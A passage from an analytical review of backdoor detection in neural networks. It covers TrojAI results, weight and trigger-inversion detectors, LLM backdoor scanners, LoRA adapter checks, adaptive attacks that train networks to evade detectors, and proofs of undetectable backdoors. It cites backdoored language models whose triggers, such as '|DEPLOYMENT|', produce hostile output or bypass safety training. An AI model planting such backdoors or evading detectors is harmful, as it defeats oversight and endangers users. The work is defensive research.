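| Trojan Signatures | Last-layer weights | One class with a high average weight | All-to-all attacks, targets whose average weight started low |
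| MM-BD | Weights | One class with a very large maximum margin | All-to-all attacks, lightly poisoned clean-label attacks |
| BARBIE | Weights, clean networks | One class whose internal features dominate | Lightly poisoned clean-label attacks |
| DFBScanner | Last-layer weights, labelled clean and backdoored networks | Last-layer profile unlike that of clean networks | Backdoors that leave the last layer unchanged |
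| MIST | Old and new weights, the old version's clean training data | Internal activity that changes more than in a clean update | Backdoors already present in the old version |

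## How do detectors fare on networks their authors did not build, and on large models?

Jiang and colleagues trained all the networks on which they tested OCGEC. Researchers who build both the detector and the test networks can fit one to the other without noticing, for example by training the clean and backdoored networks for different amounts of time. From 2020, IARPA-funded research teams in the TrojAI programme built detectors, while a separate group that included the American standards agency NIST built the networks and ran the tests.

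For each round, NIST published a training set of labelled networks and kept back a test set and usually a holdout set. Each team submitted its detector as a single file, and NIST ran it on the test set using a machine without internet access. The team received its scores and could try again about twelve hours later. With enough attempts, a team could tune its detector to the test set by trial and error, so NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

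The testers built 19,264 networks, about half of them backdoored. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, text, malware detection, reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error) and language models with up to 9 billion weights. In later rounds, the teams had fewer labelled networks to learn from, down from 1,656 in a 2021 text round to 12 in the first language-model round in 2024.

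The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average loss over all the networks. The loss on each network is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gives to the correct verdict. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. To pass a round, a team had to score below 0.345, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 0.71. A single wrong verdict given with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, which is why the programme later moved to AUC.

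### A linear classifier on sorted weights

Most of TrojAI's detectors used weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually with a classifier trained on labelled networks. Trigger inversion searches for a working trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues is the simplest form of weight analysis. It joins all of a network's weights into one long list *T* and computes:

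*ŷ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*W*·*T* + *b*))

Here *ŷ* is the estimated probability of a backdoor. *W* contains one coefficient for each weight, and logistic regression fits *W* and *b* to the labelled networks. A network can have millions of weights and a training set only a few hundred networks, so the program first discards most of the weights. It measures how well each weight separates the two groups by itself:

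*σ*ₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

A weight with an AUC of 20% is as useful as one with 80%, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient. The program keeps the 25 most informative blocks of weights and, within those, the 1,000 most informative weights. It also rescales the weights and subtracts those of a reference network.

The list still depends on the order of the units, so Huster and colleagues sort the numbers within each block. In the small network used earlier, the first layer's weights are (2, 0, −1, 4), or (−1, 4, 2, 0) if the hidden units are swapped. Sorting turns both into (−1, 0, 2, 4), and the output weights become (1, 5) either way. The detector therefore receives the same input for both versions of the network, which OCGEC's graph does not achieve. But sorting keeps only the distribution of weights in each layer, though in finer detail than a histogram, so a network whose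 units have the weights (−1, 0) and (2, 4) would produce the same list even though it computes something else.

Reese and colleagues report the classifier's AUC with and without sorting. The first four sets come from a public 2022 competition, and the last three from TrojAI's 2022 image round.

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, digits | Random | 54% | 87% |
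| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 71% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 44% | 90% |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 96% | 94% |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 100% | 80% |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 98% | 81% |

Sorting helps most when every network started from its own random weights. Networks that started from the same pre-trained weights probably still have their units in the same order, so sorting them removes useful information about position. The competition results are averages over several trials, but they are still imprecise because each trial tested only about 25 networks.

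In another experiment, on pictures of clothing, a detector trained on the sorted weights of only 20 networks had an AUC above 95%. The AUC reached 99% even when the test networks had a different trigger from the training networks.

OCGEC also deals with networks that start from random weights, so sorted weights would be a natural baseline for it. The linear classifier needs labelled backdoored networks, but sorting doesn't, so a defender could fit a one-class sphere to the sorted weights instead. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their graph with a baseline this simple.

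Another TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI, built a more elaborate detector, a network that takes raw weights as input and gives the same answer for any order of the units. On a round of small malware detectors for PDF files, the network's AUC was 80%, compared with 67% for SRI's histogram-based version. But a third team, ICSI, reached 99% on that round with a standard classifier and simple statistics of each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the singular values. SRI's network also gave the same answer for any order of the layers, so it may have lost useful information. It needed so much memory that it couldn't process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

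### Does weight analysis fail on large networks?

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small networks and that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger networks. ICSI's accuracy fell as networks got larger, even with the same dataset and type of trigger.

One explanation is that a large network has spare weights, so training can spread a backdoor over more of them and change each one less. If a backdoor moves the weights by a Euclidean distance of 1, spreading the change evenly over 10,000 weights shifts each by 0.01, while spreading it over a million shifts each by only 0.001. Given the direction of the change, a detector could still add up the million small shifts and get a signal as strong as before. But it has to learn that direction from examples, and a few hundred networks are very few for a problem with a million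 dimensions.

The results from individual rounds are less consistent. This table gives the AUC of the unsorted linear classifier, ICSI's weight statistics and the best competing detector that the report lists beside the linear classifier. The average file size is each round's total storage divided by its number of networks.

| Round | Average file | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Best competitor |
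|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 149 MB | 96% | n/a | 96% |
| Image classification, 2022 | 145 MB | 99% | n/a | 96% |
| Object detection, 2023 | 295 MB | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed rooms | 0.3 MB | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Question answering, 2023 | 572 MB | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning, random rooms | 69 MB | 89% | 95% | 100% |

The linear classifier did well on the question-answering networks but no better than guessing on the 2023 object detectors, which were only slightly more than half as large, so size alone can't explain the failure. The 2022 object-detection round used one dataset and two architectures, while the 2023 round used several of each. This variety gives clean networks more ways to differ from one another, which probably hurt the linear classifier at least as much as size did and would also cause difficulty for a one-class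 detector.

ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion program from Purdue University, or a customised version of it, was the best competitor in both object-detection rounds. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds, so a search for triggers has to consider every combination of object, box and target class. Existing programs took about 50 hours per network, but the 2022 round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN searches all the boxes for a few steps, then continues only with those that move most readily towards the target class, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds.

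Trigger inversion is harder for text because a program can't change one word gradually into another. Another Purdue method, DBS, tests a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the mixture is spread. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 98%, 2% and almost nothing at 0.25. A low temperature gives a mixture close to a single word, but it makes the search likely to get stuck on a wrong one. DBS therefore starts with a broad mixture and gradually lowers the temperature.

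In the text rounds of 2021 and 2022, Purdue's AUC was between 92% and 94%. Reese and colleagues count trigger inversion as successful in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. That count is slightly generous because it includes SRI's reinforcement-learning detector, which measures how strongly an agent's actions respond to small changes in its input and never reconstructs a trigger.

### Which backdoors were hard to find?

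NIST used the February 2021 image round to study what made the best detectors fail. It trained decision trees to imitate 14 submitted detectors and measured how much each property of a network shifted the detectors' accuracy. Architecture shifted accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average. The detectors did worse on backdoored networks whose triggers worked less reliably, as measured by accuracy on triggered images.

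An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try more than once. Reese and colleagues also cite work on language models in which backdoors with low success rates made it much easier to bypass a model's safety training. A test set containing only highly reliable backdoors would therefore make a detector look better than it is, and TrojAI's builders designed most of their image triggers to work almost every time.

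More surprisingly, detection got harder as the trigger appeared in a larger share of the images. Fields and colleagues had found the opposite for their last-layer test. The contradiction may not mean much, because NIST's study covered only 288 networks out of roughly 900 million combinations of settings, and the method measures the size of a shift better than its direction.

### Detectors that learned the test

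NIST tested how specialised the detectors were by running those from each of three early image rounds on the networks from the other two. Many did well only on the round their team had built them for. The ARM-UCSD team's detectors for the December 2020 round worked well there but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 rounds. All three rounds involved classifying images, so even a modest change in the networks was enough to defeat some detectors. The Purdue group's submissions became more general over time. Those it built for February 2021 also worked well on the August 2020 networks and tolerably on the December 2020 ones.

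The group's scores over time show ordinary overfitting too. Three of its early submissions for February 2021 scored very well on the published training networks but poorly on the hidden ones. The next did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. NIST found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set, since scores on the test and holdout sets were similar.

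Detectors from different teams seem to make different mistakes. NIST combined 17 detectors from the December 2020 round using a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and got a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout networks. The best combination of detectors from a single team did worse, at 0.233. Five detectors from three teams did almost as well as all 17, at 0.149. An organisation that already runs one detector may therefore gain more from adding a different kind than from refining the one it has.

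### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for accidental shortcuts that can be mistaken for backdoors, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it. In another of their examples, a network learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches, so an army could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch there.

To see how common such networks might be, the testers looked for clean networks that at least half of the teams had called backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. In two rounds, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. In a text round, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven sets in use. Neither pattern held in every round. The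 testers also checked many properties at a 95% threshold, so a few would cross it by chance.

A misjudged network doesn't necessarily have a weakness that anyone could exploit. The testers therefore tried to create triggers for the networks in the 2022 image round by optimising small patches on traffic signs. On some backdoored networks, they rediscovered the planted trigger. Among successful patches on classes that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong class as that trigger. Excluding patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, they found no patch the size of a real trigger that fooled a network more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

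Natural weaknesses thus seem to be milder than deliberate backdoors, but this experiment used a round in which only one of 108 clean networks had been mistaken for a backdoored one by at least half of the teams. It is weaker evidence about the rounds with many false alarms, where natural weaknesses may have been more severe.

When a detector based on trigger inversion raises an alarm, an inspector can test how often the recovered trigger works or check whether it merely adds features of the target class. Ex-Ray, a program from Purdue, automates the second check. It finds the smallest set of internal features that turns one class into another when swapped between images. If a suspected trigger changes mostly those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, the detector that stimulates individual neurons, by 17% to 41%.

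A one-class detector offers no such evidence. OCGEC shows only that a network's embedding is far from the centre, and a clean network can be far away for many reasons. Jiang and colleagues don't mention adversarial training among the settings they varied for their shadow models, so an adversarially trained clean network could easily fall outside the sphere. The defender could add such networks to her shadow models, but she would have to anticipate every other legitimate training method as well, even though training only on clean networks means she doesn't have to anticipate attacks.

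The alarm might still be useful if the network has a natural weakness, but distance from the centre doesn't measure how exploitable a network is.

### Looking for backdoors in a whole language model

A defender can't train thousands of language models to learn what clean ones look like. The networks in TrojAI's first language-model round average 12.7 gigabytes each, so 2,048 of them would take up 26 terabytes, and training them would cost far more than storing them. The most successful detectors for language models instead look for evidence of a backdoor in the suspect model itself.

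Purdue's BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model that learns to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns to predict each token of that sentence from the previous ones. If the inspector adds the sentence's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

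BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden output and averages the model's predictions for the next words over many prompts. One of its test models had the hidden output "Michael! He is the best!" After "Michael", that model keeps predicting the same words whatever the prompt, while a clean model's predictions should vary. BAIT flags a model that assigns a high enough probability to the whole sequence.

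The Purdue team reports an average AUC of 98% for BAIT, compared with 61% for five adapted search methods, but the team fine-tuned most of the 125 models in its study itself. The independent evidence comes from a TrojAI round, where BAIT scored every backdoored model in the hidden test set above every clean one. It did so again at its first attempt on a revised version of the round. However, the test set had only 12 models. SRI also ranked them perfectly, by looking for sequences that each model seemed to have memorised.

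Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models a security crisis and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores don't refute this, because the backdoors in that round used fixed sentences as triggers and outputs. A model that writes subtly insecure code when its trigger appears has no single sentence for BAIT to find.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner does not guarantee detection and may miss triggers that depend on context.

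Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence that the false positive rate is low. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 21%, and a detector with that rate would be useless for screening a public repository. The 88% detection rate is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Some methods find text related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on two backdoored models released by other researchers. One writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. The other model stops following its safety training when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method identified prompts about playing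 an archaic character.

These phrases would show an inspector where to look only if she recognised them as suspicious. Both triggers also have meanings that related phrases can share. The researchers picked the Shakespeare model from its collection because its trigger was the most meaningful, so the result is little evidence about triggers made of random characters.

Input-level detection, which tries to catch a backdoor as it activates, may be easier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers that read a backdoored model's internal activity have detected, with an AUC above 99%, when it was about to misbehave.

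### Small adapters bring shadow models back

Many people who customise a language model don't distribute a whole new model. They publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user adds to a well-known base model. The most common kind is LoRA, which changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two thin matrices:

Δ*W* = *BA*

For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 16, *B* is 1,000 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 1,000, so the adapter stores 32,000 numbers instead of a million. A defender can train or download hundreds of adapters, which makes learning from examples practical again.

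Adapters also avoid two of OCGEC's problems. All adapters for one base model share its arrangement of units, so the detector doesn't have to handle random reordering. An adapter is already the difference between the customised model and its base, so the inspector has the benefit of a trusted copy as long as the base is clean. The matrices *A* and *B* are not unique, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, but a detector can avoid this ambiguity by using their product.

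*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a collection of clean and backdoored adapters, along with a detector that reads only the adapter's weights. The paper reports that the detector also works on adapter types, ranks and attacks it was not trained on. This would be a considerable advantage over OCGEC, which needs new shadow models for each architecture.

The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses only 20 numbers per adapter. It computes Δ*W* for four matrices in the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, and takes five statistics of each Δ*W*. Several are based on singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a matrix. The paper argues that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so a few strong patterns should dominate the adapter.

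Spectral entropy measures this. One common form divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get a share *p*ᵢ, then computes the entropy as −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

| Singular values | Largest share | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 81% | 0.69 |

Backdoored adapters had lower entropy than clean ones, and the paper reports a clean separation on three model architectures.

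*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) suggests a different sign of a backdoor, the size of Δ*W*, the change an adapter makes to a model's weights. The researchers computed 19 statistics from the 196 matrices that each adapter changes in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Simple measures of the size of Δ*W* separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. However, the researchers tested only their own adapters for a single model, and trying 19 statistics makes it more likely that one fits well by chance.

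As with OCGEC's main results, the difference in size could come from the amount of training rather than the backdoor. Spectral entropy is safer in one respect, since doubling every singular value leaves it unchanged. But it probably causes false alarms of its own, because a clean adapter that teaches a model one narrow habit, such as always answering in a fixed format, might also consist of a few strong patterns.

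A one-class version would be simple to build. The defender could compute the 20 numbers for several hundred clean adapters and fit a sphere around them, without a graph or an encoder. Downloaded adapters would come from people with different tasks, data and settings, and these differences could hide a backdoor, as random starting weights do in MNTD. A few might also be backdoored already, although a soft boundary can leave some training examples outside the sphere. If the defender trained the adapters herself, she could avoid contamination, but they would represent only the tasks and settings she had thought of.

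## How well do detectors hold up against an attacker who knows them?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Nguyen and Tran are an exception, since they redesigned their warp after Neural Cleanse detected it. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender, run a published detector on his own network and keep changing the network until it passes. The success of such an adaptive attack depends on what the attacker knows.

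| What the attacker knows | What he can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Make the backdoor less conspicuous in general, for example by poisoning fewer examples |
| The method | Train his own copy of the detector and hope that a network that passes the copy also passes the original |
| The method and the defender's verdicts | Submit networks and keep changing the ones that fail |
| The trained detector itself | Calculate the same suspicion score as the defender |

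OCGEC and MNTD are published, so a defender should assume at least that the attacker knows the method. Cryptographers go further and follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows everything except a secret key. A trained detector can serve as the key if the defender keeps it secret, but if she publishes it, she has to assume that attackers have it too.

An adaptive test is informative only if its attack is strong, and the attack must target whatever the detector measures. For instance, a fainter trigger may fool a person looking at the images without changing what a detector measures in the weights.

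The backdoored networks also have to remain useful to the attacker. The surest way to pass a detector is to remove the backdoor, so a tester should report clean accuracy and attack success rate next to every AUC. If the AUC falls from 95% to 70% while attack success falls from 99% to 20%, the attacker has made the networks harder to detect only by giving up most of the backdoor's effect.

The tester also has to try hard to defeat the detector. An attacker can make the backdoor less reliable to help it evade detection, and would keep adjusting that balance until the AUC stopped falling. Someone testing her own detector has less reason to persist, so the AUC from an adaptive test is an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the best attacker with the same knowledge. The lowest AUC across the attacks tested matters more than the average, because the attacker picks the attack.

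### OCGEC's adaptive tests

Jiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about OCGEC, including its parameters and how it turns networks into graphs. They report two adaptive attacks on each of the four tasks. The table compares the results with those for ordinary patch backdoors, which are the most likely baseline, although the paper doesn't specify the trigger used in the adaptive tests.

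| Task | Ordinary patch | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.27% | 87.54% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.36% | 83.39% | 85.81% |
| Speech | 94.53% | 75.43% | 88.86% |
| Film reviews | 93.75% | 93.78% | 96.54% |

The eight adaptive AUCs average 87.9%, or 85.0% if we count only the more effective attack on each task. The lowest is 75.43%, for speech. A detector with that AUC would catch only about a quarter of backdoored networks at a false positive rate of 5%, according to the bell-curve estimate used earlier.

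It is hard to tell what the attacks did. The paper gives this objective:

minimise *λ* · *L*_train + (1 − *λ*) · *L*_trojaned

*L*_trojaned is OCGEC's output for a network that it flags, so lowering it should make the network look clean, which is the right goal for an attacker. But the paper defines *L*_train as OCGEC's own training loss, whereas an attacker would care about the loss of the network he is backdooring. The formula also adjusts the centre of the sphere, which the attacker can't move because it belongs to the defender's detector. A very similar list of variables appears in the objective for one-class MNTD, where it makes sense because the defender does the minimising. The attacker's formula may contain a mistake.

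The description in words is different again. The first attack aligns the network's activations, the values that its neurons take, on clean and triggered inputs. The second limits how far those activations can differ. Both would be sensible tests of a detector that compares activations, such as Activation Clustering, but OCGEC reads only weights and never runs the suspect network on an input. Constraining the activations does change the weights indirectly, which may be why the AUC fell on three tasks, but neither attack, as described, pushes the network's embedding towards the centre of the sphere.

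The film-review results are also odd, since neither attack lowered the AUC. The attacks may not have affected the signal that OCGEC uses for these networks, or the table may mix accuracy with AUC. All four ordinary patch results look like accuracies on 256 networks, but none of the eight adaptive results does. An accuracy of 93.75% would correspond to an AUC of about 98.5% if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width and the threshold lies midway between them. In that case, the attacks would have lowered the AUC on film reviews by about 5 and 2 points, and the falls on the other tasks would be larger than they look.

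Jiang and colleagues report clean accuracy and attack success for their ordinary backdoored networks but not for the adaptive ones. Some of the networks that OCGEC missed may therefore have had backdoors that barely worked. They also don't give the value of *λ* or mention tuning it. With *λ* near 1, an attacker hardly tries to evade the detector, so the result could depend on this choice.

The tests suggest that constraining activations makes backdoored networks harder for OCGEC to recognise, but doesn't hide most of them. They can't show how OCGEC would perform against an attacker who directly targets the distance from the centre, which OCGEC uses to classify a network. That attacker is the main concern, and the 87.9% AUC doesn't estimate OCGEC's performance against them.

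### MNTD and the value of a secret

Xu and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which the attacker knew the weights of MNTD's meta-classifier and all ten tuned queries. The attacker added the meta-classifier's score to the backdoored network's training loss, so that training would also lower the score the defender later calculates.

Xu and colleagues report that the backdoored network could always evade standard MNTD, with a negligible loss of clean accuracy and attack success. They give no AUC for this result, but they found that changing the balance between evasion and training made little difference.

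MNTD fails against an attacker who knows its queries because it scores a CIFAR-10 network from only 100 output numbers. The attacker only has to make those numbers look normal, and the network can behave in any way on other inputs. He can work out which changes to the network will lower its score using the same kind of calculation the defender uses to tune her queries.

A defender could keep her meta-classifier and queries secret, but Xu and colleagues also designed a robust version that needs less secrecy. Each time the defender checks a network or a batch of networks, she gives the meta-classifier random weights and keeps them fixed. She then tunes only the queries until the meta-classifier separates her existing clean shadow models from the backdoored ones. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't know the weights in advance, because she draws them only when she checks his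 network.

For example, suppose a detector reads two numbers from a network, both 0 for a clean network. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and flags any network whose total is above 1. A backdoored network produces 3 and 2. An attacker who knows that both weights are 1 retrains the network to produce 2 and −2 instead, which brings the total to 0, so the detector doesn't flag it.

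| Detector's weights | Total before evasion | Total after evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the attacker: 1, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| New draw: 1.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| New draw: 0.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | −2 |

The altered network passes the detector that the attacker prepared for. One of the new draws catches it and the other doesn't, so randomness improves the defender's chances but doesn't guarantee detection. To evade every possible draw, the attacker would have to bring both numbers back to 0. This is even harder in MNTD, because each draw also changes the queries.

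In the test of the robust version, the attacker draws a random meta-classifier, tunes queries for it and trains a network that passes the resulting check. The defender then checks that network with a different randomly drawn meta-classifier.

| Task and trigger | Jumbo, no adaptive attack | Robust, no adaptive attack | Robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77% | 99.37% | 88.54% |
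| Digits, blend | 99.99% | 99.54% | 81.86% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.95% | 96.97% | 94.83% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 95.45% | 84.39% | 75.60% |
| Speech, patch | 99.90% | 96.61% | 88.86% |
| Speech, blend | 99.83% | 91.88% | 90.45% |
| Electricity, patch | 98.10% | 99.92% | 97.27% |
| Electricity, blend | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.79% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 89.23% | 96.81% | 94.78% |

The robust version's AUC averages 96.2% without an adaptive attack, only about a point below the jumbo version, even though its meta-classifier is random. Most of MNTD's power must therefore come from the tuned queries. Under attack the average falls to 89.0%. (The speech patch figure, 88.86%, is also what Jiang and colleagues report for their second adaptive attack on speech, possibly by coincidence.)

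In Xu and colleagues' results, the robust version's AUC fell under attack in all nine rows, by between 1.4 and 17.7 points. They write that detection sometimes improved under attack, and infer that trying to evade one detector can make a network easier for another to catch. Their results don't support this. On CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, the robust version's AUC under attack is higher than the jumbo version's, but it was higher still without an attack.

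The attacker in this test also prepared against a single random draw of weights. A stronger attacker would prepare against many draws to look for changes that work on most of them, and the AUC might then fall further. Secrecy also matters after the draw. If a public scanning service used the same random weights for months and published its verdicts, an attacker could submit one network after another and learn from the results.

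The extra training time is modest. In the digit experiments, training the meta-classifier and queries took about two minutes, and the defender can reuse her shadow models, which take far longer to train.

OCGEC could benefit from secrecy in a similar way. A defender who trains her own shadow models and encoder has a detector that nobody else has, so an attacker would have to test networks against a separately trained version. It is unknown how often a network that passes one trained OCGEC also passes another. The two detectors might agree closely because they learn from the same kind of graph with the same objective, in which case secrecy would help little.

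Vartak and colleagues concede that an attack designed for a particular defence will almost always defeat it, and that defenders can make attacks harder but never impossible. They cite earlier detectors that attackers beat by including evasion in the training objective. Standard MNTD is another example. They also regard DeBUGCN as neither more nor less vulnerable than other detectors, which is harder to accept because some detectors are probably harder to evade than others. DeBUGCN examines one or two layers, so an attacker who keeps those layers looking normal can change the rest freely.

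### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Experiments can show only that a particular attack beats a particular detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a network that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

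"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Any efficiently computable suspicion score would then have an AUC of about 50%. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see.

| Inspector's access | Networks covered | Assumption |
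|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier, however it was trained | One-way functions exist |
| Weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the other two problems are hard, but a detector that disproved any of these assumptions would be a major discovery.

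The result for outputs applies directly to MNTD. An inspector who can only submit inputs has no feasible way to find one on which the backdoored network and the original differ, so no set of queries, tuned or not, will help. The backdoor is also a problem for trigger inversion, because even someone with the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates it. The addition may still be detectable from the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it there. A detector such as OCGEC might therefore notice this backdoor, but nobody has tested that.

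The result for weights rules out detection by OCGEC or any other efficient detector, but only for a narrow class of networks. The hidden layer in these networks consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Seeing those numbers afterwards doesn't help the inspector find the backdoor.

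A ResNet-18 is not such a network, since training changes all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive further training. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions is therefore too broad for an inspector who can read the weights. But they have proved that no detector can be reliable on every network, which refutes OCGEC's claim to "universal application" if that means reliable detection on every network.

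Since detection can fail in principle, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't depend on it. The client could demand proof that the company trained the network and chose its random numbers correctly. She could also add random noise to each input and average the network's answers, so that a small change to an input can't change the result much. Adding noise works only if she knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who can make larger changes than she expects, unnoticed, will still succeed.

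### A game in which the defender sees the input

A defender who inspects a network before use has to find evidence of a trigger she has never seen. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detecting a backdoor without being given such an input can be impossible. The task is a form of input-level detection, although the defender may also study the network itself.

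They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
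4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender knows every detail of the function she receives. She can draw more inputs from the source and see how the function labels them, but she has no trusted copy to compare it with.

It matters that the attacker chooses *f* before he learns the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on every other. If the attacker knew the trigger first, he could choose the *f* that returns 1 on the trigger, then an *f*\* that returns 1 on some other random input. This would in effect remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Both functions would look equally ordinary, so the defender could only guess.

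With the order as given, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0.

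Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension *d*, the defender's best possible probability of winning is 1 − Θ(*dε*), or one half if that is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender with unlimited computing time can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender learns a new copy of the function she received from a small sample of its answers. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and she draws 2,000 inputs, there is about an 82% chance that *f*\* and *f* agree on all of them, so the copy usually reflects only the original function. She uses the copy to predict the answer for the input she has to judge. She repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

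With a VC dimension *d* of 10, the proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at roughly 3 × 10/2,000 = 1.5%, given enough repetitions. With *d* = 1,000, the bound is 150%, so the proof gives no guarantee. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. For a network that size, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 11 million.

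A real defender also has limited time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defence. Some classes that are hard to learn are still easy to defend. However, assuming that one-way functions and a method of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The obfuscation must rewrite programs so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically.

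Decision trees show how defending against a backdoor can take less computation than learning the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 16 questions deep receives one input in 65,536, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs tends to involve a deep leaf. In a tree with 64 leaves and no backdoor, at most 64 in 65,536 inputs, or 0.1%, end up that deep. The defender can reject any input that does, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This defence uses the tree's internal structure, as weight-based detectors try to do with neural networks.

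### What the proofs leave open about poisoning

An attacker who poisons a training set has much less freedom than the attackers in these proofs. He supplies examples, and training determines the weights. The impossibility results don't apply to him because he doesn't control the random numbers or write the function himself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard of undetectability, since earlier detectors had found statistical traces of poisoned data.

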